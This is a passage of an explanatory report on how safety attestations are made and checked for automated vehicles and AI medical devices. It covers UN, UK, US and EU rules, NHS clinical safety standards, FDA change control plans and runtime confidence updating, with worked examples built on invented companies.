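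Both texts have the same main parts. According to UN News (2026), the manufacturer must have an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system, and test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria. The manufacturer must then present a safety case and combine simulation with track tests and driving on real roads. After release, it must monitor the vehicles and report significant safety events. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria, according to minutes in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulation.

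The choice of scenarios illustrates this approach. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post from a company that sells testing software, cites a paragraph requiring the safety concept to describe how the manufacturer selected scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. These must include normal driving, critical situations that require prompt action, and failures such as a broken sensor. Passing many tests is not enough without a reason to believe that they cover the conditions the vehicle will meet.

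A late proposal for the global text, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would also have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation tool. This matters especially for learned perception, because a simulator may model a car's movements accurately but produce unrealistic images of wet tarmac at night. Such a simulator could be credible for testing the brakes but not the pedestrian detector.

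### A competent and careful driver

Under the UN rules, a driving system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, proposed guidance treats "competent and careful human driver" as a general concept. Manufacturers explain how they determine and apply it, and no single approach is presumed better than the others.

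The reaction time that a manufacturer assumes for a careful driver can decide whether a crash counts as acceptable. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car that is travelling at 50 km/h and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. If one manufacturer assumes a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, its careful driver stops after about 24 metres, so its driving system must avoid the collision too. If another assumes 1.5 seconds, its careful driver needs nearly 35 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h, so a system that did the same would meet the standard. Both manufacturers could truthfully attest that their cars match a competent and careful driver.

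A reader can understand such an attestation only if its stated basis includes the assumed reaction time. The flexibility is defensible while engineers are still learning how to model good driving, but authorities will have to compare the models. Otherwise, the least demanding one will become the standard in practice.

### Gaps that the regulators have already found

In October 2026, within months of the vote, British officials submitted a paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, on mismatches within Regulation No. 185. Some requirements have no specific assessment provision, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. A manufacturer could therefore claim compliance with a requirement that assessors had no clear instructions to check, and the certificate would not show this.

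Official guidance may also arrive after the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a draft that covers the structure of the safety case, confirmatory tests and the thresholds for reporting incidents. The forum could adopt it in March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so applicants would work from a draft for about the first two months.

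Japan's paper for the October meeting concerns "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task from perception to decision. It says that the decisions of these systems are hard to understand, their behaviour is hard to reproduce and the cause of an accident is hard to find. A conventional safety case splits the claim that the car is safe into claims about perception, planning and braking, and gives evidence for each. An end-to-end system has no separate pedestrian detector to test against its own target, so its safety case has to rely more on tests of the whole car and on any independent monitor.

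The Netherlands has proposed that manufacturers run an AI management system for data, training, testing and changes to models. This would avoid special AI tests and repeat approval of each model update. It would be practical for companies that release software every few weeks, but a well-run process can still produce a bad network. The FAA sees the same weakness in aviation's draft standard.

A British paper proposes letting an authority approve a driving system separately from the car, as it already does for tyres and lamps. A supplier could then undergo one audit instead of one for every vehicle type. The paper also warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility might become unclear. Alder Motors would face the same difficulty that it had with Rowan Models' training data, except that Rowan would now hold an official certificate. Alder's engineers might be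 tempted to rely on that certificate for matters the assessor had not examined.

### Reports from vehicles in use

Because so much depends on monitoring, regulators need measurements that warn them before people are hurt. Crashes and injuries are "lagging" indicators, which record harm already done, while near misses and risky behaviour are "leading" indicators. A European Commission study, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested simple leading indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time left before a collision at current speeds scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that, given one random crash and one random stretch of normal driving, the measure would identify the crash about 88 percent of the time.

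These are good results for such simple measures, but crashes are so rare that most alarms would still be false. If a threshold flags 80 percent of the stretches that end in a crash and 20 percent of ordinary ones, and one stretch in 100,000 ends in a crash, only about one flagged stretch in 25,000 would end in a crash. The indicator would be useless for judging a single journey, but a sudden rise in the share of flagged stretches after a software update would be worth investigating.

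### Britain names the person who answers for the information

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows a vehicle to be authorised if it can drive itself safely and legally. Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The entity must be of good repute and have the money and competence to meet its obligations. While the vehicle is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is largely immune from prosecution for how it drives.

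The Act also provides for a nominated individual, who is responsible for the information that the company gives to the government. The company commits a crime if it gives false or misleading information relevant to vehicle safety, or withholds safety information that it has a duty to provide. The offence is aggravated if the misconduct contributes to a death or serious injury. The nominated individual can also be liable, but those who took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence have a defence.

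These offences closely fit the Cruise case. A report that described the first impact but omitted the dragging would expose the company to prosecution, and a particular person would have had a strong reason to ask what the video showed before the report went out. The threat of prosecution may also lead staff to have lawyers review every sentence and to volunteer less information. Making it an offence to withhold information, as well as to falsify it, limits that risk because staying silent can also lead to prosecution.

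A separate statement of principles sets the safety standard, and the government consulted on it in 2026. By law, the principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In the report that led to the Act, the Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart had considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and a driver safer than the average. Some consultees thought all three were too low. The commissions also considered whether the risk is fairly distributed, since a vehicle could be safer on average but more dangerous for one group, as SMIRK was for its construction worker.

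### The United States: certification without a safety case

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no authority approves the type in advance. Inside Global Tech noted in May 2026 that there was no federal safety rule for automated driving systems. The label on a driverless Alder's door pillar would therefore be a valid attestation about its brakes, lights and seat belts, but would not cover the software that controls braking. Some states fill part of the gap by requiring permits, so California could act against Cruise even though the federal government had no approval to withdraw.

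In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme called AV STEP, under which independent assessors would have reviewed participating companies' safety cases and management systems. The agency withdrew the proposal in June 2026, the same month the UN forum adopted its rules, and has since turned to voluntary guidance. According to an NHTSA paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a year-long consultation opened on 31 July 2026, and the guidance may include chapters on safety cases, safety management and testing.

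The SELF DRIVE bill (H.R. 7390) and a substitute text for it contain clauses on safety cases. According to UL Standards & Engagement, a separate bill on commercial trucks, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require manufacturers to establish a safety case, with arguments and evidence that the automated vehicle is at least as safe as one without the system. The organisation publishes the UL 4600 standard and would gain from such a law. The bills impose no duties on manufacturers unless Congress enacts them.

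The American approach has the advantage that a company can improve its vehicles without waiting for an official, and regulators don't have to endorse arguments that they lack the staff to check. But a company has much more reason to write a rigorous safety case when a sceptical outsider has the right to read it. If Congress requires manufacturers to write safety cases, the most important provisions will be those that set out who can demand to see them and what happens if that reader isn't persuaded.

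### Tesla's approval and the undisclosed evidence

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's supervised driving system in 2026 on evidence that the public cannot examine. The system steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver must supervise it throughout. It is a driver assistance system of the kind covered by UN Regulation No. 171, in which UNECE, the UN body that hosts WP.29, states that "the responsibility remains with the driver". The rules for driverless vehicles therefore do not apply to it. Tesla sought approval partly under that regulation and partly under an EU exemption for new technology, which requires evidence of at least equivalent safety. Approval under the exemption is at first valid only in the country that grants it, but other countries may choose to accept it.

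Regulators have sound reasons to keep some evidence confidential. Test files can reveal designs to competitors, and companies may record fewer of their own doubts if they expect publication. If the exact tests were public, manufacturers could prepare for those and neglect everything else. The EU's regulation on driverless vehicles reflects this reasoning. The manufacturer holds the detailed hazard analysis, and must keep it for ten years after production ends and make it available to the authority's inspectors. On this view, the public relies on the inspectors' competence, much as airline passengers do.

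The critics' strongest reason for disclosure is that a headline safety figure can mislead even if every number behind it is correct. Suppose that drivers have 0.2 crashes per million kilometres on motorways and 1.0 in towns, and that an assistance system makes no difference to either rate. If drivers do 80 percent of their assisted kilometres on motorways, and 20 percent of their unassisted ones, the rates come out like this:

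| | Share on motorways | Crashes per million km |
|---|---|---|
| System on | 80% | 0.36 |
| System off | 20% | 0.84 |

The useless system appears to cut crashes by 57 percent. An outsider cannot detect the mistake from the two totals alone, but can see it in a breakdown by road type, which reveals no trade secrets.

The safety of a supervised system also depends on how its drivers behave, which a test by trained staff may not reveal. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, makes the related point, about rules for driverless vehicles, that showing a vehicle can perform a driving task doesn't ensure that an ordinary driver will know how to operate it safely. For Tesla's system, outsiders would want to know how often drivers looked away, how quickly they took over and how long they were observed, since a short trial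 would miss any growth in drivers' trust over several months.

Because countries recognise each other's approvals, secrecy is also a problem between governments. In the talks on Regulation No. 185, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities would also cover authorities that receive another country's approval. Britain's representative answered that it would apply only to authorities that grant approvals, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs. A receiving country may therefore have to rely on an assessment it did not make.

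Partial disclosure would be better than either full disclosure or complete secrecy. An authority could publish the claims, the conditions of use, the comparison with other drivers, the results by road type and the names of the assessors, and keep source code, raw recordings and details of future tests confidential. If RDW's evidence is as good as its decision implies, publishing such a summary would strengthen the approval and do Tesla little harm.

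### Approval as an experiment on public roads

Some critics go further and argue that approval has become a continuing experiment on pedestrians who never agreed to take part. They say that the manufacturer cannot prove in advance that its vehicle is safe, so the authority accepts a plausible argument and waits for the reports. In their view, each software update partly restarts the experiment, and a company that improves its vehicles by learning from crashes depends on some crashes happening.

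Supporters of approval usually accept these facts but argue that a regulator who insisted on proof beforehand would never approve any vehicle, even one much safer than a human driver. They add that people never consented to sharing the road with tired, drunk or newly qualified drivers either. If automated vehicles are safer, each year of delay leads to deaths they would have prevented. On this view, monitoring is a precaution against the remaining doubt. Older cars had much less monitoring, because regulators largely left them alone after approval until somebody complained.

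The reply is convincing about the need to act before the evidence is complete, but less so about the terms on which companies may act. Researchers who test a drug on people write down in advance which results would stop the trial, and often have an independent committee review the data. Europe's vehicle rules already include some comparable protections, such as a defined area of operation, compulsory reports and a certificate that the authority can withdraw. The draft UN guidance adds thresholds for when a company must report an occurrence, but these do not establish which results should take the vehicles off the road.

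Before service begins, a company could set out in its safety case which events will make it restrict or suspend the service. Alder Motors, for example, might commit to halving its shuttle's maximum speed if nine pedestrians step out in front of it within 30,000 kilometres, and to suspending the service if the software causes one serious injury. It might also commit its head of safety to giving either order within a day. The authority could then approve those limits along with the vehicle.

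## Medical devices, machinery and models that change after approval, 2019 to 2026

An attestation can go out of date without any accident. If the manufacturer retrains the model, or a customer starts using it somewhere new, the signed statement no longer describes the product or how it is used. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that US regulators assess a medical device at one point in time and expect it to stay largely the same, whereas AI devices are expected to change.

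The example is Larch Scan, an invented program from Larch Medical, the maker of the morphine pump. It checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and moves suspicious images to the top of the radiologist's queue.

### The clinical safety officer in England

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has had two safety standards for health software since 2009. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to hospitals and other organisations that use the software. Both require a named clinical safety officer to oversee the work. The officer must be a registered clinician trained in risk management.

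The officer's main working document is the hazard log. Larch Scan's log might include this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The program does not flag a collapsed lung |
| Possible cause | An X-ray machine unlike those in the training data |
| Harm | Treatment starts hours late, and the patient could die |
| Control | A radiologist reads every X-ray the same day, flagged or not |
| Evidence | Larch's test report; the hospital's staffing rota |
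| Remaining risk | Low, if the hospital keeps to the rota |

For an AI tool, the difficult part is deciding what belongs in the first row. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four clinical hazards for the AI Clinician, a program that recommends treatment for sepsis. Clinicians are far better placed than programmers to define such hazards.

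The clinical safety case report summarises the argument that people have understood the risks and dealt with them well enough, according to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a plan for assuring an AI tool. The officer approves the hazard log, the safety case report and the plan for the risk work. This approval is a named attestation about clinical risk, but senior management remains accountable for the decision to use the software.

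Larch Medical can reuse one DCB0129 safety case for every customer, but each hospital needs its own case under DCB0160. Suppose that Larch Scan finds 94 percent of collapsed lungs and correctly passes 92 percent of other X-rays. In a trauma unit where one patient in ten has a collapsed lung, 57 percent of its alarms are right. If the hospital starts using it with the same weights on routine X-rays, where one patient in a hundred has a collapsed lung, only 11 percent are right, and staff may learn to ignore it. The hospital's own officer could have known about that decision, unlike Larch's officer, Nadia Holt.

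### Most tools have no recorded safety case

In early 2025, researchers sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, by Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, reports that the organisations were running 14,747 deployments of digital tools, with a product counted once for each organisation that uses it.

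| Recorded safety cases | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Both | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% |
| Hospital's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent because different organisations answered different questions. The headline estimate of more than 10,000 tools without any safety case is extrapolated from the 5,982 that organisations reported. A missing record also doesn't prove that nobody did the work. However, the figures may understate the problem, because the survey didn't measure the quality of existing safety cases and some organisations defined health software very narrowly. One counted only its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient records). Two of the researchers have businesses that provide clinical safety services, but only a very large error would make these figures reassuring.

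The survey covered all digital tools and did not separate out AI, so the share of AI tools with safety cases could be higher or lower. Even in ordinary software, faults can stay hidden for years. The QRISK2 calculator, which estimates the risk of heart disease and stroke, gave wrong scores in one widely used system for seven years because of errors in translating medical codes. The errors affected at least 260,000 people.

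One reason for the poor record is that officers have too little time. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (2026) reports a follow-up study in which NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, had an average of 1.3 full-time officers. Trusts in the first study averaged 107 deployments, so each full-time officer would have about 82 tools to look after and under three working days a year for each. This overstates the time available, since most officers also have other duties. Their training typically takes nine to twelve hours, according to Oskrochi and colleagues.

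The standards are also old. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) was still the active version of DCB0129 in summer 2026. In its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, NHS England acknowledges that the two standards don't adequately address the risks of AI. All eleven of the review's focus groups wanted them to remain mandatory. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards*.

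NHS England says that health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, which is weaker than the "mandatory" legal requirement that Oskrochi and colleagues describe. Parliament has since provided for a duty to comply, and since February 2026 that duty can be applied to software suppliers too. Future versions of the standards are likely to use these powers. Nobody monitors compliance centrally at present, and a new duty won't achieve much unless somebody checks.

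The government takes a similar approach to AI tools already in use. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026), a health minister said that local NHS organisations are responsible for monitoring them. Khozam (2025), a hospital pharmacist, argues in *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* that clinical teams should own version records, audit trails and the ability to roll back to the previous version. These are fairly basic requests, since an officer who can't find out which version is running can't tell whether the safety case still applies.

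### Changes that the US regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission when a change could significantly affect a medical device's safety. A company that retrains its software every few months would face almost continuous review. In 2019 the agency proposed a "predetermined change control plan", in which a company describes future changes and the agency approves them together with the device.

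FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve.
- The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks fixed beforehand.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests control the risks.

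The current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps these three parts. The plan should contain only a limited number of specific changes that the company can test, so "We will improve accuracy" would be too vague. Test data should generally come from several sites that supplied no training data, and the device's labelling should warn users that updates may change its performance.

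If Larch Medical follows its plan, it can release a new version without asking the FDA again, and the agency doesn't intend to review the change later. Someone at Larch therefore makes a decision that the regulator would otherwise have made. This resembles delegated approval in aviation, except that the FDA relies on the plan instead of appointing a person to approve changes. Larch's quality system must record who approved the change, but the guidance doesn't make that person answerable to the FDA in the way that an aviation designee is answerable to the aviation regulator.

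A device changed in breach of the plan is generally "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek to seize it or stop its sale. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission.

### Three new versions of Larch Scan

Suppose the only change Larch Scan's approved plan allows is retraining on more X-rays of adults taken on fixed machines. The protocol requires a test on 400 new X-rays that show a collapsed lung and 2,000 that don't. For each group, the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the share classified correctly must be at least 90 percent.

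| | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data added | Fixed machines | Fixed machines | Portable machines, for use at the bedside |
| Collapsed lungs found | 376 of 400 (94.0%) | 368 of 400 (92.0%) | 388 of 400 (97.0%) |
| Lower limit | 91.2% | 88.9% | 94.8% |
| Other X-rays correctly passed | 1,840 of 2,000 (92.0%) | 1,850 of 2,000 (92.5%) | 1,860 of 2,000 (93.0%) |
| Lower limit | 90.7% | 91.3% | 91.8% |
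| Outcome | Larch may release it | It fails the protocol | It needs a new submission |

Version 2 passes. Version 3 is the kind of change that the FDA approved, but its score of 92 percent comes from 400 X-rays, too few to rule out a true rate below 90 percent. Larch can drop it without breaching the plan. Version 4 has the best results but is the only version outside the plan. The protocol was not designed to test for the ways in which patients who need a bedside X-ray differ from others. They are often too ill to stand, their X-rays look different, and a missed collapse may be more dangerous for them.

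Under a plan like this, a developer that tests enough models may eventually pass by luck. If a model's true detection rate is exactly 90 percent, it has about a 2.5 percent chance of passing the first test. If Larch trains twenty such models and tests each on fresh X-rays, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent. Testing them all on the same X-rays does not solve the problem, because the developers gradually learn what scores well on that particular test. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts, and Larch should report the failures along with the success.

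Performance could also decline gradually. If the rule allowed each version to be at most one point worse than the last, ten releases could lose ten points without a breach. The fixed floor of 90 percent prevents this. The FDA has a similar safeguard for companies that seek approval by comparing a new device with an earlier one. They must use the earlier device as it was before any changes under that earlier device's plan, unless the agency has since cleared the changed version.

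Most makers of AI devices don't use these plans, according to research reported by Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. A likely reason is that a company has to know at the time of approval what it will want to change. Larch could foresee that it would collect more X-rays, but perhaps not that hospitals would ask for a bedside version.

### Declarations and notified bodies in the European Union

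European law gives the manufacturer's signature a larger role. The manufacturer of a machine signs an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the machine meets the applicable requirements and that the manufacturer alone is responsible for the declaration. The person signing gives their name and function. For most machines, the manufacturer can sign after doing its own checks.

The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, will replace a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. For a short list of products, the manufacturer must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. The list includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. The notified body examines the design, approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system,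 or checks each unit. The manufacturer still signs the declaration afterwards.

A metal press might be designed to stop when a camera system detects a hand. If the detector keeps learning in the factory, it clearly belongs on the list. If the manufacturer trained it once and froze the weights, the manufacturer could argue that nothing about it is self-evolving, and the wording gives that argument some support. A frozen detector has the advantage of staying the same after assessment, but its weights are just as hard to review as a learning detector's, and an operator who wears an unusual glove faces much the same danger from both. A cautious manufacturer would involve a notified body in either case.

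The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, if the product needs an outside assessment. The notified body that assesses the device checks the AI requirements in the same procedure. The provider signs a declaration under the Act too.

The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. The FDA uses the same idea, but the Act covers it in a single clause and lacks the FDA's detailed advice on protocols and pass marks.

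The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the 2026 amendments moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until then, a notified body assesses an AI medical device under the medical device rules alone.

### Evidence that belongs to one version

Plans and declarations deal with changes that the manufacturer makes. To notice the other changes, somebody has to keep checking the assumptions after release. Engineers call this continuous assurance, or a dynamic safety case, a term that Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli introduced in 2015. The evidence is tied to an exact version of the model, and each important assumption has a monitor and a planned response:

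| Assumption in Larch Scan's safety case | How somebody would notice a change | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital runs version 2 | The program compares its weights with a stored checksum | It does not start |
| X-rays come from fixed machines | The image file records the machine | The X-ray joins the ordinary queue |
| About one patient in ten has a collapsed lung | Radiologists' monthly totals | Holt reviews the threshold for alarms |
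| A radiologist reads every X-ray the same day | Waiting times | The hospital's officer suspends use |

A program can handle the first two rows by itself, but the last two need a person, partly because they concern how the hospital works and partly because the right response depends on the reason for the change.

Developers can already do much of this with tools that record the origin of every data set, detect changes in the input, and automatically block a release if a required test is missing. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of such tools. Many of the studies proposed a design or built a prototype, but fewer tried it in realistic operation. The tools rarely connected what happens in use with the model's history and the people accountable for it, so a monitor may raise an alarm that never reaches whoever signed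 the safety case.

### Updating confidence while the system runs

Some researchers want to go further and recalculate confidence in a claim as results arrive. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) does this for a detector of traffic cones at motorway roadworks. The method uses the same subjective logic as the calculation for the Larch 2's shut-offs. If r results support a claim and s count against it, belief is b = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is d = s/(r + s + 2), and uncertainty is the remainder, u = 2/(r + s + 2).

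Before release, the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106. These counts give a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of only 0.0008. Herd and Heinemann then added uncertainty, because a large test is little evidence that the test data were suitable.

In use, a monitor looks at ten camera frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. The ten results form a second opinion, ω_SPI, about this safety performance indicator, and the method combines it with the existing opinion about the claim, ω:

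ω′ = ¬ω_SPI ⊠ (ω ⊕ ω_SPI)

The operation ⊕, called cumulative fusion, pools the evidence from both opinions. The sign ¬ swaps belief and disbelief, so ¬ω_SPI is the opinion that the detector is violating its limit. The operation ⊠, called the "refuting challenger", then moves part of the belief in the claim to disbelief and leaves the uncertainty unchanged. The simplest version multiplies the pooled belief by 1 − d_SPI, where d_SPI is the disbelief from the ten frames.

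Suppose that the opinion before the update rests on 94 good results and 4 bad ones, so b = 0.94, d = 0.04 and u = 0.02. The next ten frames contain three violations:

1. The ten frames alone give d_SPI = 3/12 = 0.25.
2. Pooling gives 101 good results and 7 bad ones, so b = 101/110 = 0.918, d = 0.064 and u = 0.018.
3. The penalty gives b = 0.918 × 0.75 = 0.689. Disbelief rises to 0.293, and uncertainty stays at 0.018.

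| Next ten frames | Belief if one only pools the evidence | Belief with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No violations | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| One violation | 0.936 | 0.858 |
| Three violations | 0.918 | 0.689 |

Herd and Heinemann impose this penalty intentionally because they want a violation to have an immediate effect, and they acknowledge that their rule departs from ordinary Bayesian updating. The figure of 0.689 therefore no longer estimates how often anything happens. It works more like the reading on a warning gauge, and a person signing an attestation should not quote it as a probability that the car is safe.

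They tried the method in a driving simulator. In one scene, some cones hid others, the detector missed several, and belief in the claim fell and then slowly recovered. In three other scenarios, belief fell as violations accumulated, rose when there were none, and remained uncertain after a short night drive. The rule therefore behaves as designed. The experiments don't test whether a fall in belief gives useful warning of an accident, which is what a safety manager would most want to know.

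The simulator also supplied the true position of every cone, which a real car does not have. On the road, a monitor would need a substitute, such as a second sensor or a person who checks recordings later. A monitor with the same blind spots as the detector would report no violations and steadily raise confidence in a bad detector.

After the three violations in the example, it takes 47 clean groups of ten frames to bring belief back to 0.94. At 30 frames a second, that is only about 16 seconds of driving, perhaps past a single row of well-spaced cones. The method assumes that the groups are independent of one another, which Herd and Heinemann plan to relax. Until they do, a long stretch of easy road can raise belief in the detector more than the evidence justifies.

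### Has anybody decided anything?

An attestation requires somebody to review the evidence and make a decision. Critics of automatic updates object that this may not happen when one program retrains the model, a second tests it, a third releases it and a fourth recalculates confidence in its safety. If version 9 of the model then harms a patient, every program may have worked as designed, even though nobody had judged that version fit for use.

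The usual reply is that people made the decision earlier, when they approved the rule. The FDA takes roughly this view. It will consider plans in which software updates itself, and suggests that companies limit what these updates may do. This argument is convincing for version 2 of Larch Scan, where the approved rule covered the change and the test addressed its risks. It is much weaker when something happens that the people who wrote the rule did not foresee, as they may not have foreseen bedside X-rays.

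Defenders also point out that a human signature on each update may be worth little. The people who signed for the Nimrod had not read the reports. An English safety officer overseeing 82 tools, each updated monthly, would have to approve about four updates every working day. A good automatic test would probably catch more faulty versions than that officer. But this is as much a reason to make fewer updates or appoint more officers as it is to automate approval.

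A better approach is to treat good and bad evidence differently. Software can reduce confidence, limit the system or withdraw it at once, because a delay could injure somebody, but only a person should reverse these steps or release a new version. In the cone example, the car would slow down at roadworks after the three violations, and an engineer would look at the frames before lifting the restriction. The engineer would see that some cones had hidden others, which nobody could tell from the number 0.689. Herd and Heinemann's proposal allows this, since safety managers act on the trends and record their decisions for auditors. The drawback is some lost service, for instance when a false alarm switches off a useful tool on a Friday night and nobody can review it until Monday.

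The wording of the attestation should match what the signatory did. Nadia Holt could honestly sign that she had approved the rule for releasing new versions of Larch Scan, for twelve months and at most ten retraining attempts. If she had never seen version 9's results, she couldn't honestly sign that it was safe.
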